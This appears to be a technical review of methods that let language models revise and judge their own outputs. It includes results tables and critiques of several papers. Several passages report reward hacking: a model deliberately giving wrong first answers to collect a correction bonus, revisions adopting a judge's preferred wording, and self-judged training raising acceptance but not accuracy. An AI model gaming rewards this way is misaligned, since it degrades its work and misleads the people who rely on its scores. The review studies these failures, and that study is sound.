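| Comparison | GPT-4 | Reward model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations: PIT vs original | +28.1 | +14.0 | – |
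| Conversations: Self-Refine vs original | +43.8 | +8.9 | – |
| Conversations: PIT vs Self-Refine | −3.9 | +3.7 | +23.5 |
| Summaries: PIT vs original | +20.3 | +7.2 | – |
| Synthetic instructions: PIT vs original | +33.6 | – | – |
| Synthetic instructions: PIT vs Self-Refine | +10.2 | – | – |

PIT improved on the original answers in all three datasets, according to every judge that compared them. In conversations, though, GPT-4 slightly preferred Self-Refine, and the reward model slightly preferred PIT.

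Wang and colleagues then asked five people to judge 170 conversations. Two of them compared each pair of revisions, in shuffled order, and a revision won only if both preferred it. PIT won 80 comparisons and lost 40, with 50 ties. A lead that large is unlikely to be due to chance, whereas GPT-4 had preferred Self-Refine by only five conversations out of 128.

Both automatic judges may have been biased. The reward model was trained on the same preference data as PIT. According to Wang and colleagues, GPT-4 favours long, detailed answers, which Self-Refine tends to produce. However, GPT-4 was prompted to ignore length and to count detail only if it was relevant.

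In one published example, a user asks where the name "Black Friday" comes from. Self-Refine's revision also discusses how stressful the day is for shoppers. PIT's revision gives two explanations in two sentences but drops the original answer's detail that Philadelphia police had used the term. GPT-4 preferred Self-Refine's revision, while the human judges preferred PIT's. The example fits the explanation about length, but the paper doesn't report the average length of either method's answers.

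A judge's overall accuracy would not have revealed this problem. On ordinary pairs of conversational answers, GPT-4 agreed with the human labels 71.5% of the time and the reward model 69.1%. Yet Self-Refine led the original answers by 43.8 points according to one judge and 8.9 according to the other. If a judge's mistakes consistently favour one method, averaging over more examples doesn't remove them. Unfortunately, nobody asked the human judges to compare PIT with the original answers, even though the size of that improvement depends so much on the judge.

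### Repeated revision and written reflections

PIT can revise its own revisions. Wang and colleagues ran five rounds and had the independent reward model compare every version with every other. They turned the results into Elo scores, a rating system borrowed from chess:

| Version | PIT, conversations | Self-Refine, conversations | PIT, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 921 | 921 | 900 |
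| Round 1 | 1033 | 1001 | 1022 |
| Round 2 | 1016 | 982 | 1049 |
| Round 3 | 1018 | 995 | 1031 |
| Round 4 | 1036 | 990 | 985 |
| Round 5 | 1025 | 982 | 1013 |

PIT's first revisions scored 112 points higher than the original conversations, which corresponds to winning about 66% of comparisons. Almost all of the improvement came in the first round. After that the scores went up and down, and the ranking of the later rounds changed when Wang and colleagues shuffled the comparisons. All the revised versions still scored higher than the originals.

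In one example, a user asks how many terms a mayor can serve. PIT's first revision is a long paragraph that makes one point, about limiting a mayor's power, three times, and the next four rounds repeat the paragraph almost word for word. Self-Refine's answer instead turns into a list of a mayor's duties. Wang and colleagues suggest that revision could stop when the answer no longer changes.

They also tried adding a written reflection before the revision, using only imitation and the synthetic instructions. GPT-4 judged the results worse than those without a reflection. They suspect the reflections in the training data, which a larger model had written, were poor. Revising didn't require a written critique here, as in the comparison of direct and critiqued revisions in *Constitutional AI*.

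*Self-Improving Robust Preference Optimization* (Choi, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2024) trains the writer and the reviser against each other. The reviser learns to improve the writer's answers, while the writer learns to produce answers that the reviser can't improve. Both learn directly from stored preferences, without a separate round of reinforcement learning. On XSum, a set of news articles to summarise, the method reached a 90% win rate after five revisions, 15 points above DPO. Cohere later used it in training its model *Command A* (2025).

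### R²-Write: rewarding revisions that the model carries out

PIT rewards only the finished revision. In *R²-Write*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also reward the reflection that leads to it. They noticed that extended reasoning helps greatly in maths but does little for writing. It raised Qwen3-8B's score from 86.8% to 96.4% on a set of MATH problems, but only from 71.2 to 71.8 out of 100 on WritingBench, a collection of writing tasks. When reasoning about a text, the model mostly planned what to write and seldom checked a draft or changed its approach.

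To create each training example of revision, one model wrote a draft and another judged it against a list of criteria. The first model rephrased the feedback as its own thoughts, beginning with phrases such as "Wait, I found that...", and revised the draft. Only revisions that scored higher than the previous version went into the example. Training on 3,000 of these examples taught Qwen3-8B to draft, reflect and revise within its reasoning before giving a final text.

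Reinforcement learning followed, with a reward in two parts. For the answer reward R_a, a judge compares the final text with a good reference text and gives 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. For the process reward R_p, the judge finds each passage in the reasoning where the model identifies a problem and proposes a solution. It then checks whether

- the problem is real,
- the proposed change fits the criteria, and
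- the final text includes the change.

A reflection scores +1 if it passes all three checks and −1 otherwise, and R_p is the average of these scores. In a published example, a reflection on a plan for a shopping centre's anniversary identified that a light show overlapped with a celebrity appearance in the same space. The reflection would pass only if the final plan moved one of them.

The total reward is

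αR_a + (1 − α)R_p if R_a is above 0, and 0 otherwise.

Liu and colleagues withhold the process reward from losing texts so that the model can't earn anything for neat reflections that end in a poor text. But this also spares those texts the penalty for bad reflections. With α = 0.25, the value they give, the totals are:

| Final text | No reflection passes | Half pass | All pass |
|---|---|---|---|
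| Beats the reference | −0.50 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Ties with it | −0.63 | 0.13 | 0.88 |
| Loses to it | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Liu and colleagues' formula gives the answer reward a weight of 0.25. With that weight, a text that beats the reference earns less than one that loses if fewer than a third of its reflections pass. That would be an odd incentive, and it may not be what they used, because they describe 0.25 as controlling the weight of the process reward. If the weights were swapped, winning and tied texts would always earn more than losing ones.

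The main results for Qwen3-8B are below. In the second test, the model writes research reports based on supplied sources. Higher scores are better on both tests.

| Training | WritingBench | Report quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.8 | 5.98 |
| Imitation of final texts only | 76.7 | 6.60 |
| Imitation of a larger model's ordinary reasoning | 78.8 | 6.60 |
| The same, then answer reward | 80.2 | 7.25 |
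| Imitation of reflection and revision | 80.7 | 7.19 |
| The same, then answer reward | 82.2 | 7.46 |
| The same, then answer and process reward | 83.8 | 7.80 |

The process reward accounted for 1.6 of the 12 points gained on WritingBench and shortened the reasoning by about 20%. On a translation test, it made almost no difference, with accuracy slightly higher and fluency slightly lower. How much of the gains depends on reflection is harder to determine. Examples of reflection and revision worked better than examples of ordinary reasoning, but their final texts had also gone through several rounds of feedback from a judge. The version trained on final texts alone had the same improved texts but no reasoning, not even a plan. A fairer comparison would keep the improved texts and remove only the reflections.

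Liu and colleagues also gave the reflections a score of their own, which the process reward raised from 0.660 to 0.805 on WritingBench. Since this score uses the same three checks as the reward, the increase shows that the model learned what the training rewarded, but is weak evidence that an independent reader would find the reflections better.

In another experiment, without the examples of revision, rewarding answers by having the judge compare each text with a reference produced a WritingBench score of 78.4, while having it rate each text on its own produced 73.4. As in PIT, a comparison seems to be more informative than an isolated score, though here the judge also had the advantage of seeing a good text.

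### Critiques that the writer can use

When one model writes the critique and another revises, the revision's score also depends on how well the reviser can use the advice. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues measured this on WritingBench in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) by changing one model at a time. Larger critics wrote critiques that a judge rated more highly, but the revisions hardly improved. Given the same critiques, larger revisers followed them more closely and improved their texts more.

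Kim and colleagues therefore have a judge read the request, the first text, the critique and the revision. The judge gives the critique one score based on whether the weakness was real, whether the writer followed the advice, and whether that aspect of the text improved. GRPO then compares several critiques of the same text. This resembles the checks in *R²-Write*, but the reward goes to a separate critic.

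A critic with 8 billion parameters trained this way outperformed an untrained one with 120 billion. It also outperformed critics rewarded only for the quality of the revision or only for that of the critique. Training alternates between the writer, which learns by DPO to prefer the revised texts to its first ones, and the critic, which adapts to the improved writer. This raised Qwen3-8B's WritingBench score from 72.3 to 76.7.

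*Critique-RL* (2025) uses a simpler method for summaries. A reward model scores the original summary, and the critic first learns to predict that score. It then learns to give advice that raises the score of the revised summary, while still predicting the original's score accurately. The critic can therefore learn the reward model's errors as well as its accurate scores.

### Can a judge recognise better writing?

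Language models supplied nearly all the scores for these writing systems. For *R²-Write*, three experts reviewed judges' evaluations of 100 texts and agreed with 90.3% of them. But the experts saw each judge's score and reasons before deciding. This is an easier test for the judge than comparing its scores with independent ones.

The results in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) were much less favourable. On 4,729 comparisons of writing quality, more than half of them by experts, general-purpose language models, including the reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek-R1, did little better than chance. They did especially badly when one text was by a person and the other by a model, and one model preferred an imitation of the Nobel laureate Annie Ernaux to a passage she wrote. Newer judges may well do better, and judges with detailed criteria for each task, as in *R²-Write*,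 have an easier job.

Chakrabarty and colleagues trained their own reward models on paragraphs that a language model had written and professional writers had then edited. The best model agreed with 74% of the judgements in their collection. In every training pair, the edited version counted as better, so the model may have learned partly to recognise signs of human editing.

They then used the reward model to choose among several revisions of a draft. Nine experienced writers agreed with its choices 66% of the time, and 72.2% of the time when the scores differed by more than one point on a ten-point scale. A system could use that margin to decide when to replace a draft, but the writers would still disagree with more than a quarter of its choices.

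## Can a model act as its own reward model?

So far, the scores have come from an answer checker, a separate reward model or another language model acting as a judge. A policy that could score its own answers would need no second model at test time, and perhaps no answer key in training. The usual argument for self-scoring is that judging an answer is easier than producing one. For example, noticing that a mystery's ending is predictable is easier than writing an unpredictable one.

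Some methods use the model's own judgments of its answers as the training reward. Others train against an answer key, and the model uses its judgments only after training, to decide whether to revise an answer.

### Is judging easier than answering?

*Language Model Self-Improvement by Reinforcement Learning Contemplation* (Pang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested the premise with FLAN-T5, a family of fairly small models. Each model wrote sentences that had to use a set of given concepts, such as "dog", "frisbee" and "catch". People marked the sentences, and the same model then judged whether each one met the requirement. For comparison, the last column below shows the calculated accuracy of a judge that gives every sentence the same verdict, whichever is more often right.

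| Model size | Sentences people accepted | Model's verdicts that were right | Same verdict every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 780 million | 27% | 42% | 73% |
| 3 billion | 39% | 54% | 61% |
| 11 billion | 60% | 66% | 60% |

The verdicts were right more often than the sentences, but the two percentages aren't comparable because a verdict has only two possible values. They therefore don't support Pang and colleagues' conclusion that judging is simpler. The smallest model's verdicts were less accurate than random guessing, and only the largest model did better than always giving the same verdict.

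An inaccurate judge can still provide a useful reward. Let t be the share of right answers it accepts and n the share of wrong answers it rejects. If acceptance earns 1 and rejection 0, a right answer earns t on average and a wrong one earns 1 − n. The reward therefore favours right answers whenever

t + n > 1.

A judge that accepts every right answer and rejects 20% of wrong ones meets this condition, even though it would judge only 42% of the smallest model's sentences correctly. We can't tell from overall accuracy whether FLAN-T5 judged this way.

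In a second, more informative experiment, the model answered questions from 27 difficult reasoning tasks, judged each answer, and tried again if it had judged the answer wrong. Average accuracy rose from 34.9% to 36.7%. Rejecting answers at random should leave accuracy about the same, so the model's judgments must have carried some information. But accuracy rose on only 16 tasks and fell on seven, including a sarcasm task where it fell from 65.5% to 59.4%.

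### Reinforcement learning contemplation

Reinforcement learning contemplation (RLC) turns these verdicts into a reward. The policy answers a question that has no answer key, and a frozen copy of the original model judges whether the answer is correct. The reward is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". For summaries, the frozen copy gives a rating from 1 to 10 instead. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) with a KL penalty then trains the policy to make highly rated answers more probable. The policy writes one answer and never revises it, so RLC tests self-judgement as a reward but not self-correction.

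The table gives average accuracy on 12 of the reasoning tasks for the 780-million-parameter model.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original model, one answer | 31.2% |
| Best of 40 answers, by the model's own judgement | 28.4% |
| Most common of 40 answers | 35.5% |
| RLC | 37.1% |
| The same training with correct answers as the reward | 43.9% |

RLC produced a little under half the improvement that training with correct answers did. Some of that gain was only a recovery from unusually poor answers. On yes/no puzzles about who is lying, RLC raised accuracy from 43.6% to 52.9%, which is roughly what guessing would achieve, while training with correct answers raised it to 72.2%.

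Using the model's own judgement to choose among 40 answers lowered accuracy on seven of the 12 tasks. This may be because a yes/no verdict leaves many candidates tied, and one picked at random from these is often worse than the model's most probable answer. Training has the advantage of averaging over many noisy verdicts.

*Language Model Self-improvement by Reinforcement Learning Contemplation without External Supervision* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the experiments to newer models with 3 billion parameters. Pang and colleagues report that RLC improved Llama 3.2's accuracy on GSM8K by 15% and Qwen 2.5 Coder's on HumanEval by 14%. They also trained the original FLAN-T5 model on eight tasks at once, and both its answers and its verdicts became more accurate on tasks it hadn't seen. They take this as a sign that improvement could continue, with better verdicts leading to better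 answers. However, the judge in RLC is frozen, so their training could not use the better verdicts. As with RetroAgent's predictions, even a judge that accepts everything becomes more accurate when the answers improve.

The RLC paper also responds to the finding that models correct themselves poorly. It attributes those failures to methods that need useful written feedback, which can be as hard to produce as the answer, whereas RLC needs only a verdict on the answer. This distinction is reasonable, but it doesn't help when reaching the verdict means solving the problem again. For example, a model has to recount the animals in a list to check how many there are. When *S²R* collected examples of checking, the models tended to solve the problem a second time even when the prompt told them not to.

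### Self-rewarding correction, step by step

Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-rewarding correction for mathematical reasoning*, trained one model to answer a question, judge its answer, and revise any answer it judged wrong. The training signal came from the answer key, and the model's own judgments guided it only at test time.

Models rarely produce this whole sequence unprompted, so Xiong and colleagues built it one part at a time, a method they call sequential rejection sampling:

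1. The model writes 50 answers to each training problem.
2. It judges each answer eight times, and the researchers keep one verdict that agrees with the answer key.
3. If the answer was wrong, the model writes eight corrections, and they keep one that is right.
4. If the answer was right, they tell the model that it was wrong and have it write four more. They keep some of the cases in which it reaches the right answer again.

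In one example, the model is asked to count the three-letter words that use only the letters A to E and include both A and B. It first answers 38. In its judgement, it calculates 125 − 101 = 24 and calls the first answer wrong. The revision then gives 24, but it adds little because the model had already solved the problem in its judgement.

The model then learned to imitate about 32,000 of these sequences. In the fourth case, it trained only on the repeated right answer, not on the false verdict before it. This teaches the model to keep a right answer even after wrongly rejecting it, while the other examples teach it to judge accurately.

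The model was then trained with reinforcement learning. It received a reward of 1 if its final answer was right and 0 otherwise, with no separate reward for its verdict. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 500 MATH problems. Xiong and colleagues report fixes and breaks as shares of all problems, which are converted here to fix and break rates.

| Training | First answers right | Final answers right | Fix rate | Break rate |
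|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, prompted to revise | 65.4% | 51.4% | 4.0% | 23.5% |
| Filtered imitation (STaR), no verdicts | 71.6% | 70.4% | 17.6% | 8.7% |
| Imitation with verdicts | 72.6% | 77.2% | 18.2% | 0.6% |
| The same, then DPO | 72.8% | 78.6% | 22.1% | 0.3% |
| The same, then PPO | 75.8% | 80.2% | 19.8% | 0.5% |
| PPO on single answers | 79.4% | 79.4% | – | – |

Learning to give a verdict first reduced the break rate from 8.7% to 0.6% but hardly changed the fix rate. PPO then raised final accuracy by 3 points, all of it from better first answers. With PPO, the self-correcting model solved only four more problems than a model trained on single answers. Its lead was larger on two harder tests, 3.9 points on OlympiadBench and 5.3 on Minerva Math.

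After PPO, the model accepted 98.6% of its right answers but rejected only 47.6% of its wrong ones. The share of errors it rejects sets a ceiling on the fix rate:

fix rate = share of wrong answers rejected × share of those that revision makes right.

The fix rate was 19.8%, so the model corrected about 42% of the wrong answers it rejected. It accepted more than half of its wrong answers. On Minerva Math, it rejected only 32.4% of its wrong answers.

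A bias towards acceptance is sensible for an accurate model, but not every model has one. Llama models trained in a similar way rejected most of their wrong answers but also about 30% of their right ones. Putting more wrong first answers in the training data made them reject even more of both.

### The comparison with an external reward model

In these Llama experiments, Xiong and colleagues also trained an external ORM on the same data. The verdict in these experiments was a yes or no without reasoning. All results are on MATH.

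| Model that answers and revises | Judge | First answers | Final answers | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | External ORM | 36.2% | 39.2% | 66.9% | 88.4% |
| Original | Self-rewarding model | 36.2% | 38.9% | 67.0% | 86.7% |
| Self-rewarding | Itself | 37.1% | 40.3% | 70.0% | 76.4% |
| Self-rewarding | Answer key | 37.1% | 46.8% | 100% | 100% |

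The self-rewarding model finished 1.1 points ahead of the system with the external ORM, but 0.9 points of that lead came from better first answers, and its ability to revise had also changed. The table doesn't include the self-rewarding model guided by the external ORM, so it doesn't show that a model's own judgments are better than a separate reward model's.

The first two rows are a cleaner comparison because only the judge differs. The external ORM did slightly better there. The self-rewarding model was worse at spotting its own errors than at spotting the original model's errors. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to distribution shift, since the verdicts in the training data were about the original model's answers. Both judges did much worse than the answer key, which would have added another 6.5 points to the self-rewarding model's accuracy.

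Xiong and colleagues also tried a reward of 1.5 for a wrong answer followed by a right one, while any other right final answer earned 1. After 150 steps of PPO, only 18.6% of first answers were right, compared with 77.6% of final ones. The model had learned to give wrong first answers so that it could earn the larger reward by correcting them. If it never changes a right answer to a wrong one, starting with a mistake earns more on average when the chance of correcting it is above 1/1.5, or 67%. Given the two accuracies, the model was correcting at least 72% of its wrong first answers.

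### S²R and PAG: rewarding the verdict as well

*S²R* uses the same sequence of answer, verdict and revision, and compares two rewards. The first depends only on whether the last answer is right. The second gives every answer +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong, and every verdict +1 if it agrees with the answer key and −1 if it doesn't. The baseline for a step is the average reward of steps with the same history, such as one wrong answer followed by an accurate verdict.

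*PAG* (Jiang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) also rewards each answer and each verdict, and adds a progress bonus for the revision. As in SCoRe, later rewards don't count towards earlier text. *PAG* scales the advantages for answers and verdicts separately because the two tasks have different typical rewards.

| Method | Reward for answers | Reward for verdicts | When the model revises |
|---|---|---|---|
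| SCoRe | Each answer, plus a progress bonus | No verdicts | Always |
| Self-rewarding correction | Final answer | None directly | After a verdict of "wrong" |
| S²R, first version | Final answer | None directly | After a verdict of "wrong" |
| S²R, second version | Each answer | Each verdict | After a verdict of "wrong" |
| PAG | Each answer, plus a progress bonus | Each verdict | After a verdict of "wrong", at most once |

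Rewarding verdicts directly made no clear difference to accuracy in *S²R*. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 84.4% on MATH with the final-answer reward and 83.4% with the reward for every step, while Qwen2-7B scored 64.8% and 65.4%. Most of the improvement came before reinforcement learning, when imitating about 3,100 examples raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy from 51.0% to 81.6%.

One way to avoid behaviour collapse is to have the model write a second answer only when it has rejected the first. Jiang and colleagues found that this worked without SCoRe's separate first stage, but the gain in accuracy was small. Qwen2.5-1.5B went from 62.2% to 65.2% on MATH with PAG, and from 61.9% to 63.9% with their version of SCoRe. With Llama 3 8B, PAG finished 1.5 points ahead of SCoRe because its first answers were better. Revision added 1.6 points with PAG and 3.2 with SCoRe.

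### DeepSeekMath-V2: grading proofs

A proof may not end in a number, so an answer key is little use for grading it. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a language model to grade proofs. They used its grades to train a proof writer, which they also taught to grade its own proofs.

The grader, or verifier, reads a problem and a proof, lists any flaws and gives a score: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound proof with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for a fundamentally flawed one. Mathematicians had scored a sample of proofs to provide the training data. If they gave a proof the score s and the verifier gives s′, the verifier earns

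1 − |s′ − s|.

The verifier can earn this reward by giving a flawed proof the right score, even if the flaws it reports don't exist. Shao and colleagues therefore had mathematicians rate the verifier's criticisms, and used those ratings to train a second grader, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the reported flaws are real and justify the score. Multiplying the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating raised the average quality of the verifier's criticisms from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in its scores. But the meta-verifier's ratings were used both in the reward and to measure quality, so mathematicians might not have found as large an improvement.

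The proof writer first trained on the verifier's scores alone. When Shao and colleagues asked it to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. They then changed the reward to cover both parts:

R = R_format × (0.76 R_Y + 0.24 R_Z), where R_Z = (1 − |s′ − s|) × R_meta.

R_Y is the verifier's score s for the proof, s′ is now the score the writer gives itself, and R_meta is the rating of its self-assessment. R_format checks that the response contains both parts in the required form. If the format is right and R_meta is 1, the rewards are:

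| Verifier's score | Writer claims 1 | Writer claims 0.5 | Writer claims 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.24 |

For any proof, an accurate assessment earns the highest reward. Unlike in RetroAgent, admitting a complete failure still earns 0.24. A correct proof always earns more than a flawed one, so a model can't increase its reward by making deliberate mistakes.

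However, the formula can favor claiming full marks even when the writer is unsure of its proof. If a proof has a 60% chance of being correct and a 40% chance of being fatally flawed, claiming 1 earns an average of 0.144 from the self-assessment, compared with 0.12 for claiming 0.5 and 0.096 for claiming 0. Only the meta-verifier's rating discourages the writer from claiming full marks for such a proof.

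At test time, the model can write a proof, assess it, and use both to write a better one, repeating this until it gives its proof full marks or reaches a limit of eight attempts. On 31 problems from the 2024 shortlist for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), average scores rose substantially as Shao and colleagues allowed more attempts. Scores rose further when they took the proof that the model rated highest from 32 separate runs. The reported scores came from the final verifier, so they are not independent of the training.

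For contests, the search was much larger. The model started with 64 proofs of each problem and graded each one 64 times. It then took the 64 best proofs, paired each with eight of its criticisms, and wrote a new proof for every pair, or 512 new proofs per round. The search stopped when a proof passed all 64 checks or after 16 rounds.

Mathematicians graded the best proofs. The model solved five of six problems from the 2025 IMO, and four of six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad with partial credit on a fifth. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. These results show that self-graded search can produce correct proofs of hard problems. Shao and colleagues didn't report a version trained without the reward for self-assessment, so how much that reward contributed is unknown.

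### Do the writer and the judge share blind spots?

A misunderstanding that leads a model to a wrong answer can also make that answer look right when the model judges it. If the model judges the answer to be right, it won't revise it. If that judgment is also the training reward, training makes the mistake more likely.

The overconfidence of DeepSeek's proof writer fits this objection, as does the share of errors that Xiong and colleagues' Qwen model accepted. *S²R* also supports it, since three models that checked their MATH answers by solving the problems again accepted 33% to 43% of wrong answers and rejected only 9% to 13% of right ones. When the models checked without solving again, they accepted 22% to 32% of wrong answers but rejected 17% to 24% of right ones. The sum t + n rose slightly for two models and fell for the third, so checking without solving again mostly made the models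 reject more answers of both kinds and didn't make them clearly better at telling right from wrong.

None of this proves that the blind spots are shared, because any judge might miss a subtle error. A good test would have the model and an equally capable but unrelated judge assess the same answers. The closest comparison here is between Xiong and colleagues' two judges of the original Llama model. The judges performed almost identically, but both had learned from the same data, so they may have had the same weaknesses.

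One defence is to keep the answer key in training, as self-rewarding correction, *S²R* and PAG do. A shared blind spot can then leave errors uncorrected at test time, but training doesn't reward them. RLC lacks this protection because it trains without an answer key. Freezing the judge stops its standards from drifting during training but preserves any faults it started with. For proofs, the nearest thing to an answer key is a proof assistant such as Lean, which checks every step but only works on proofs written in a formal language. DeepSeekMath-V2 writes in ordinary mathematical prose, so its training had to start from experts' grades.

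Training the judge separately also seems to help. DeepSeek's verifier found flaws that the proof writer had missed, although both were DeepSeek models. This suggests that a judge trained to look for errors doesn't need a different origin from the writer. The separation was only partial, because Shao and colleagues used the verifier from each round of training as the starting point for the next proof writer, and one model did both jobs in the contests.

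The judge's verdicts also need checking. In its last two rounds of training, DeepSeekMath-V2 replaced the mathematicians' labels with automatic ones. The verifier examined each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier checked every reported flaw by majority vote. A proof received the lowest score that any check had given it if enough confirmed criticisms supported that score, and full marks if no criticism was confirmed. Repetition works well against flaws that the verifier sometimes detects, but doesn't help with flaws it can't detect at all. If each check has an independent 10% chance of finding a flaw, 64 checks will all miss it only about 0.1% of the time.

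The mathematicians' grades provide some reassurance. Shao and colleagues report that the model's proofs passed all 64 checks on the contest problems it fully solved, and that it usually identified the real flaws in its proofs for the other problems. But the second finding comes from only four of the 24 problems.

*ReflectRM* (Qin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar check to a reward model that explains its choice between two answers. The model also learns to compare two of its own explanations, using pairs in which only one led to the choice people preferred. At test time, it writes eight explanations, compares the other seven with the one it was most confident in, and takes a vote among those it prefers. With Qwen3-4B, ordinary training on preferences gave an average accuracy of 73.5% on four tests of reward models. Adding the comparisons to the training gave 75.2%, and also using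 them at test time gave 76.4%. Part of the last gain may come from the voting alone. Because the same model writes and checks the explanations, it could still approve a mistake that appears in all eight.

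## When does revision raise the score but not the quality?

Revising text to raise its score from a reward model or a model judge can lead to reward hacking, because the system may find changes that the scorer overrates.

Revision can raise the score without improving quality when the judge's errors favour some texts over others and revision can produce the favoured ones. Giving every text the same unearned bonus does not cause this problem because, as Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, the judge still ranks all the texts correctly.

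Suppose a careful reader gives an answer 1 point for each true statement and subtracts 2 for each false one. A judge uses the same rule but detects only a quarter of the false statements and counts the rest as true. Each revision adds one true statement and one false one.

| Version | True | False | Accuracy | Reader's score | Judge's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 4 | 0 | 100% | 4 | 4 |
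| Revision 1 | 5 | 1 | 83% | 3 | 5.25 |
| Revision 2 | 6 | 2 | 75% | 2 | 6.5 |
| Revision 3 | 7 | 3 | 70% | 1 | 7.75 |

A better judge might still reward these revisions. If it detects a share c of the false statements, each revision changes the score by 2 − 3c on average, which is positive when c is below two thirds.

Each additional round gives the system another chance to find a feature the judge overrates. If one revision in ten contains such a feature, five rounds will turn up at least one 41% of the time, and twenty rounds 88% of the time. Written feedback speeds up the search by telling the writer what the judge scores highly. Random error also inflates the best score. If six versions are equally good and the judge's scores vary around the truth with a standard deviation of 1 point, the highest score will be about 1.3 points too high on average.

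Wahi reports that revising a working system's standing instructions raised a judge's approval rate for its explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The revision did this by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary, and the system identified defects no more precisely than before.

### Essays revised for a model judge

Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, tested whether revision can raise the score but not the quality without any training. They used 23 personal essays that people had written for college applications. In each of five rounds, a model acted first as a judge, scoring the essay from 1 to 10 against a rubric and suggesting improvements, and then as the author, using the scores and suggestions to rewrite it. They ran the experiment once with GPT-3.5 in both roles and once with GPT-4.

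Pan and colleagues also varied how many previous rounds of the exchange they gave the author and the judge. Each role got either one or three, which made four settings and 92 sequences of essays per model.

They then hired 23 annotators with a background in the humanities to grade the essays with the same rubric. Three people graded each version, and nobody saw two versions from the same sequence. An "offline" judge, which was the same model with the same rubric, also graded the essays. It saw one essay at a time, without the earlier exchange, and its scores did not influence the revisions.

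With GPT-3.5, the judge and the annotators gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then climbed well above the annotators' and stayed high, while the annotators' scores fell in the last round. Both sets of scores kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. On the rest of the rubric, the annotators' scores either did not improve after the first round or fell in the last few rounds.

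In one published sequence, about a student whose choral speaking team doesn't turn up to practice, small changes were enough to raise a score. The judge gave the first revision 7 for depth and asked for more reflection on the experience's wider implications. The author reworded the opening paragraph and added two general sentences about trust and leadership at the end, and the judge raised the depth score to 9. When the author returned the same text in the next round, the judge lowered the score for depth to 8 and the score for detail from 9 to 7, so some of the movement in the scores was evidently noise.

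Pan and colleagues suspect that the author and the judge share the same weaknesses, so revision drifts towards essays that both misjudge. But the offline judge was the same model, and its scores stayed close to the annotators', which is hard to reconcile with this explanation. The essays alone were not enough to mislead the model, so something about the exchange must have misled it.

The gap was clear in the two settings where the author and judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, and it was wider when both saw three than when both saw one. It was not statistically significant in the two settings where one saw three rounds and the other saw one. This was true even when the judge saw more rounds than the author, so a long history can't be the whole explanation. But each setting had only 23 essays, so there may still be a gap in the settings where the result wasn't significant.

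GPT-4's scores were less inflated, and the annotators' scores for its essays rose in the later rounds. Pan and colleagues suggest that stronger models may be less susceptible, but they compared only two models. In another study from the same period, *Feedback Loops with LLMs Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*, Pan, Jones and colleagues concluded that neither prompting nor scale mitigates the problem. They looked at harmful side effects, such as tweets that became more toxic as a model made them more engaging, so the two results don't strictly conflict. Rogero (2026) argued in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* that more capable models exploit rewards in more sophisticated ways.

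### Tests with newer models

*Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026) is the closest recent counterpart to the essay experiment, but unlike that experiment it had no human graders. Qwen3.6-35B reviewed and edited 984 papers submitted to language-technology conferences, for ten rounds each. The model also scored the unedited papers ten times, which gives a baseline for chance variation in the scores.

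| Editing allowed | Score rose | Score unchanged | Score fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.1% | 44.7% | 28.2% |
| No explicit limit on changes | 30.6% | 44.1% | 25.3% |
| Surface changes only | 36.0% | 41.7% | 22.4% |
| Anything, including invented results | 35.6% | 35.9% | 28.5% |

Surface edits raised the scores of 36% of papers, but this headline figure is much less striking against the baseline, where more than a quarter of scores rose with no edits. Surface edits still had a small, statistically significant effect, and they worked better than allowing the model to fabricate, which it seldom did. Without human ratings of the edited papers, we can't tell how much of the gain came from clearer writing.

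*Writing as a testbed for open ended agents* (Gooding, Lopez-Rivilla and Grefenstette, 2025) collected human ratings over ten rounds of revision, with five edits per round. GPT-4o changed little of the text, and its documents improved steadily. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made its planned edits most accurately, but it also inserted the most text, and people rated its documents below those of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Across the models, larger insertions were associated with lower ratings and larger deletions with higher ones. A judge that checked only whether each edit was made correctly would have preferred Claude's revisions.

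Revision sometimes improves a text for human readers as well as raising its score. In *Constrained Semantic Decompression in LLMs through Persian Proverb-Conditioned Story Generation* (2026), three annotators compared 40 pairs of stories without knowing which had been revised after feedback, and each preferred the revised drafts overall. *Improving Collaborative Storytelling with a Multi-Agent Framework Based on Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model editor's scores rose with every loop, but its only other evidence of improvement is an informal reading of examples. The scores could have risen whether or not the stories got better.

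The clearest recent evidence comes from *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), which trained Qwen3-4B on grade-school maths problems with an answer key. The model judged its own answers, and DPO then made the accepted ones more likely. The share of test answers it accepted rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, while the share that were correct went from 20.9% to 20.2%.

Accuracy was so low because Zhou made the model answer without reasoning first, to leave plenty of room for error. If a is the accuracy, the gap between the acceptance rate and the accuracy is

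(1 − a) × share of wrong answers accepted − a × share of right answers rejected,

so it can never exceed 1 − a. When the model could reason, its accuracy was about 84% and the gap was only 8.6 points. A model that is usually right has little to gain from a gullible judge.

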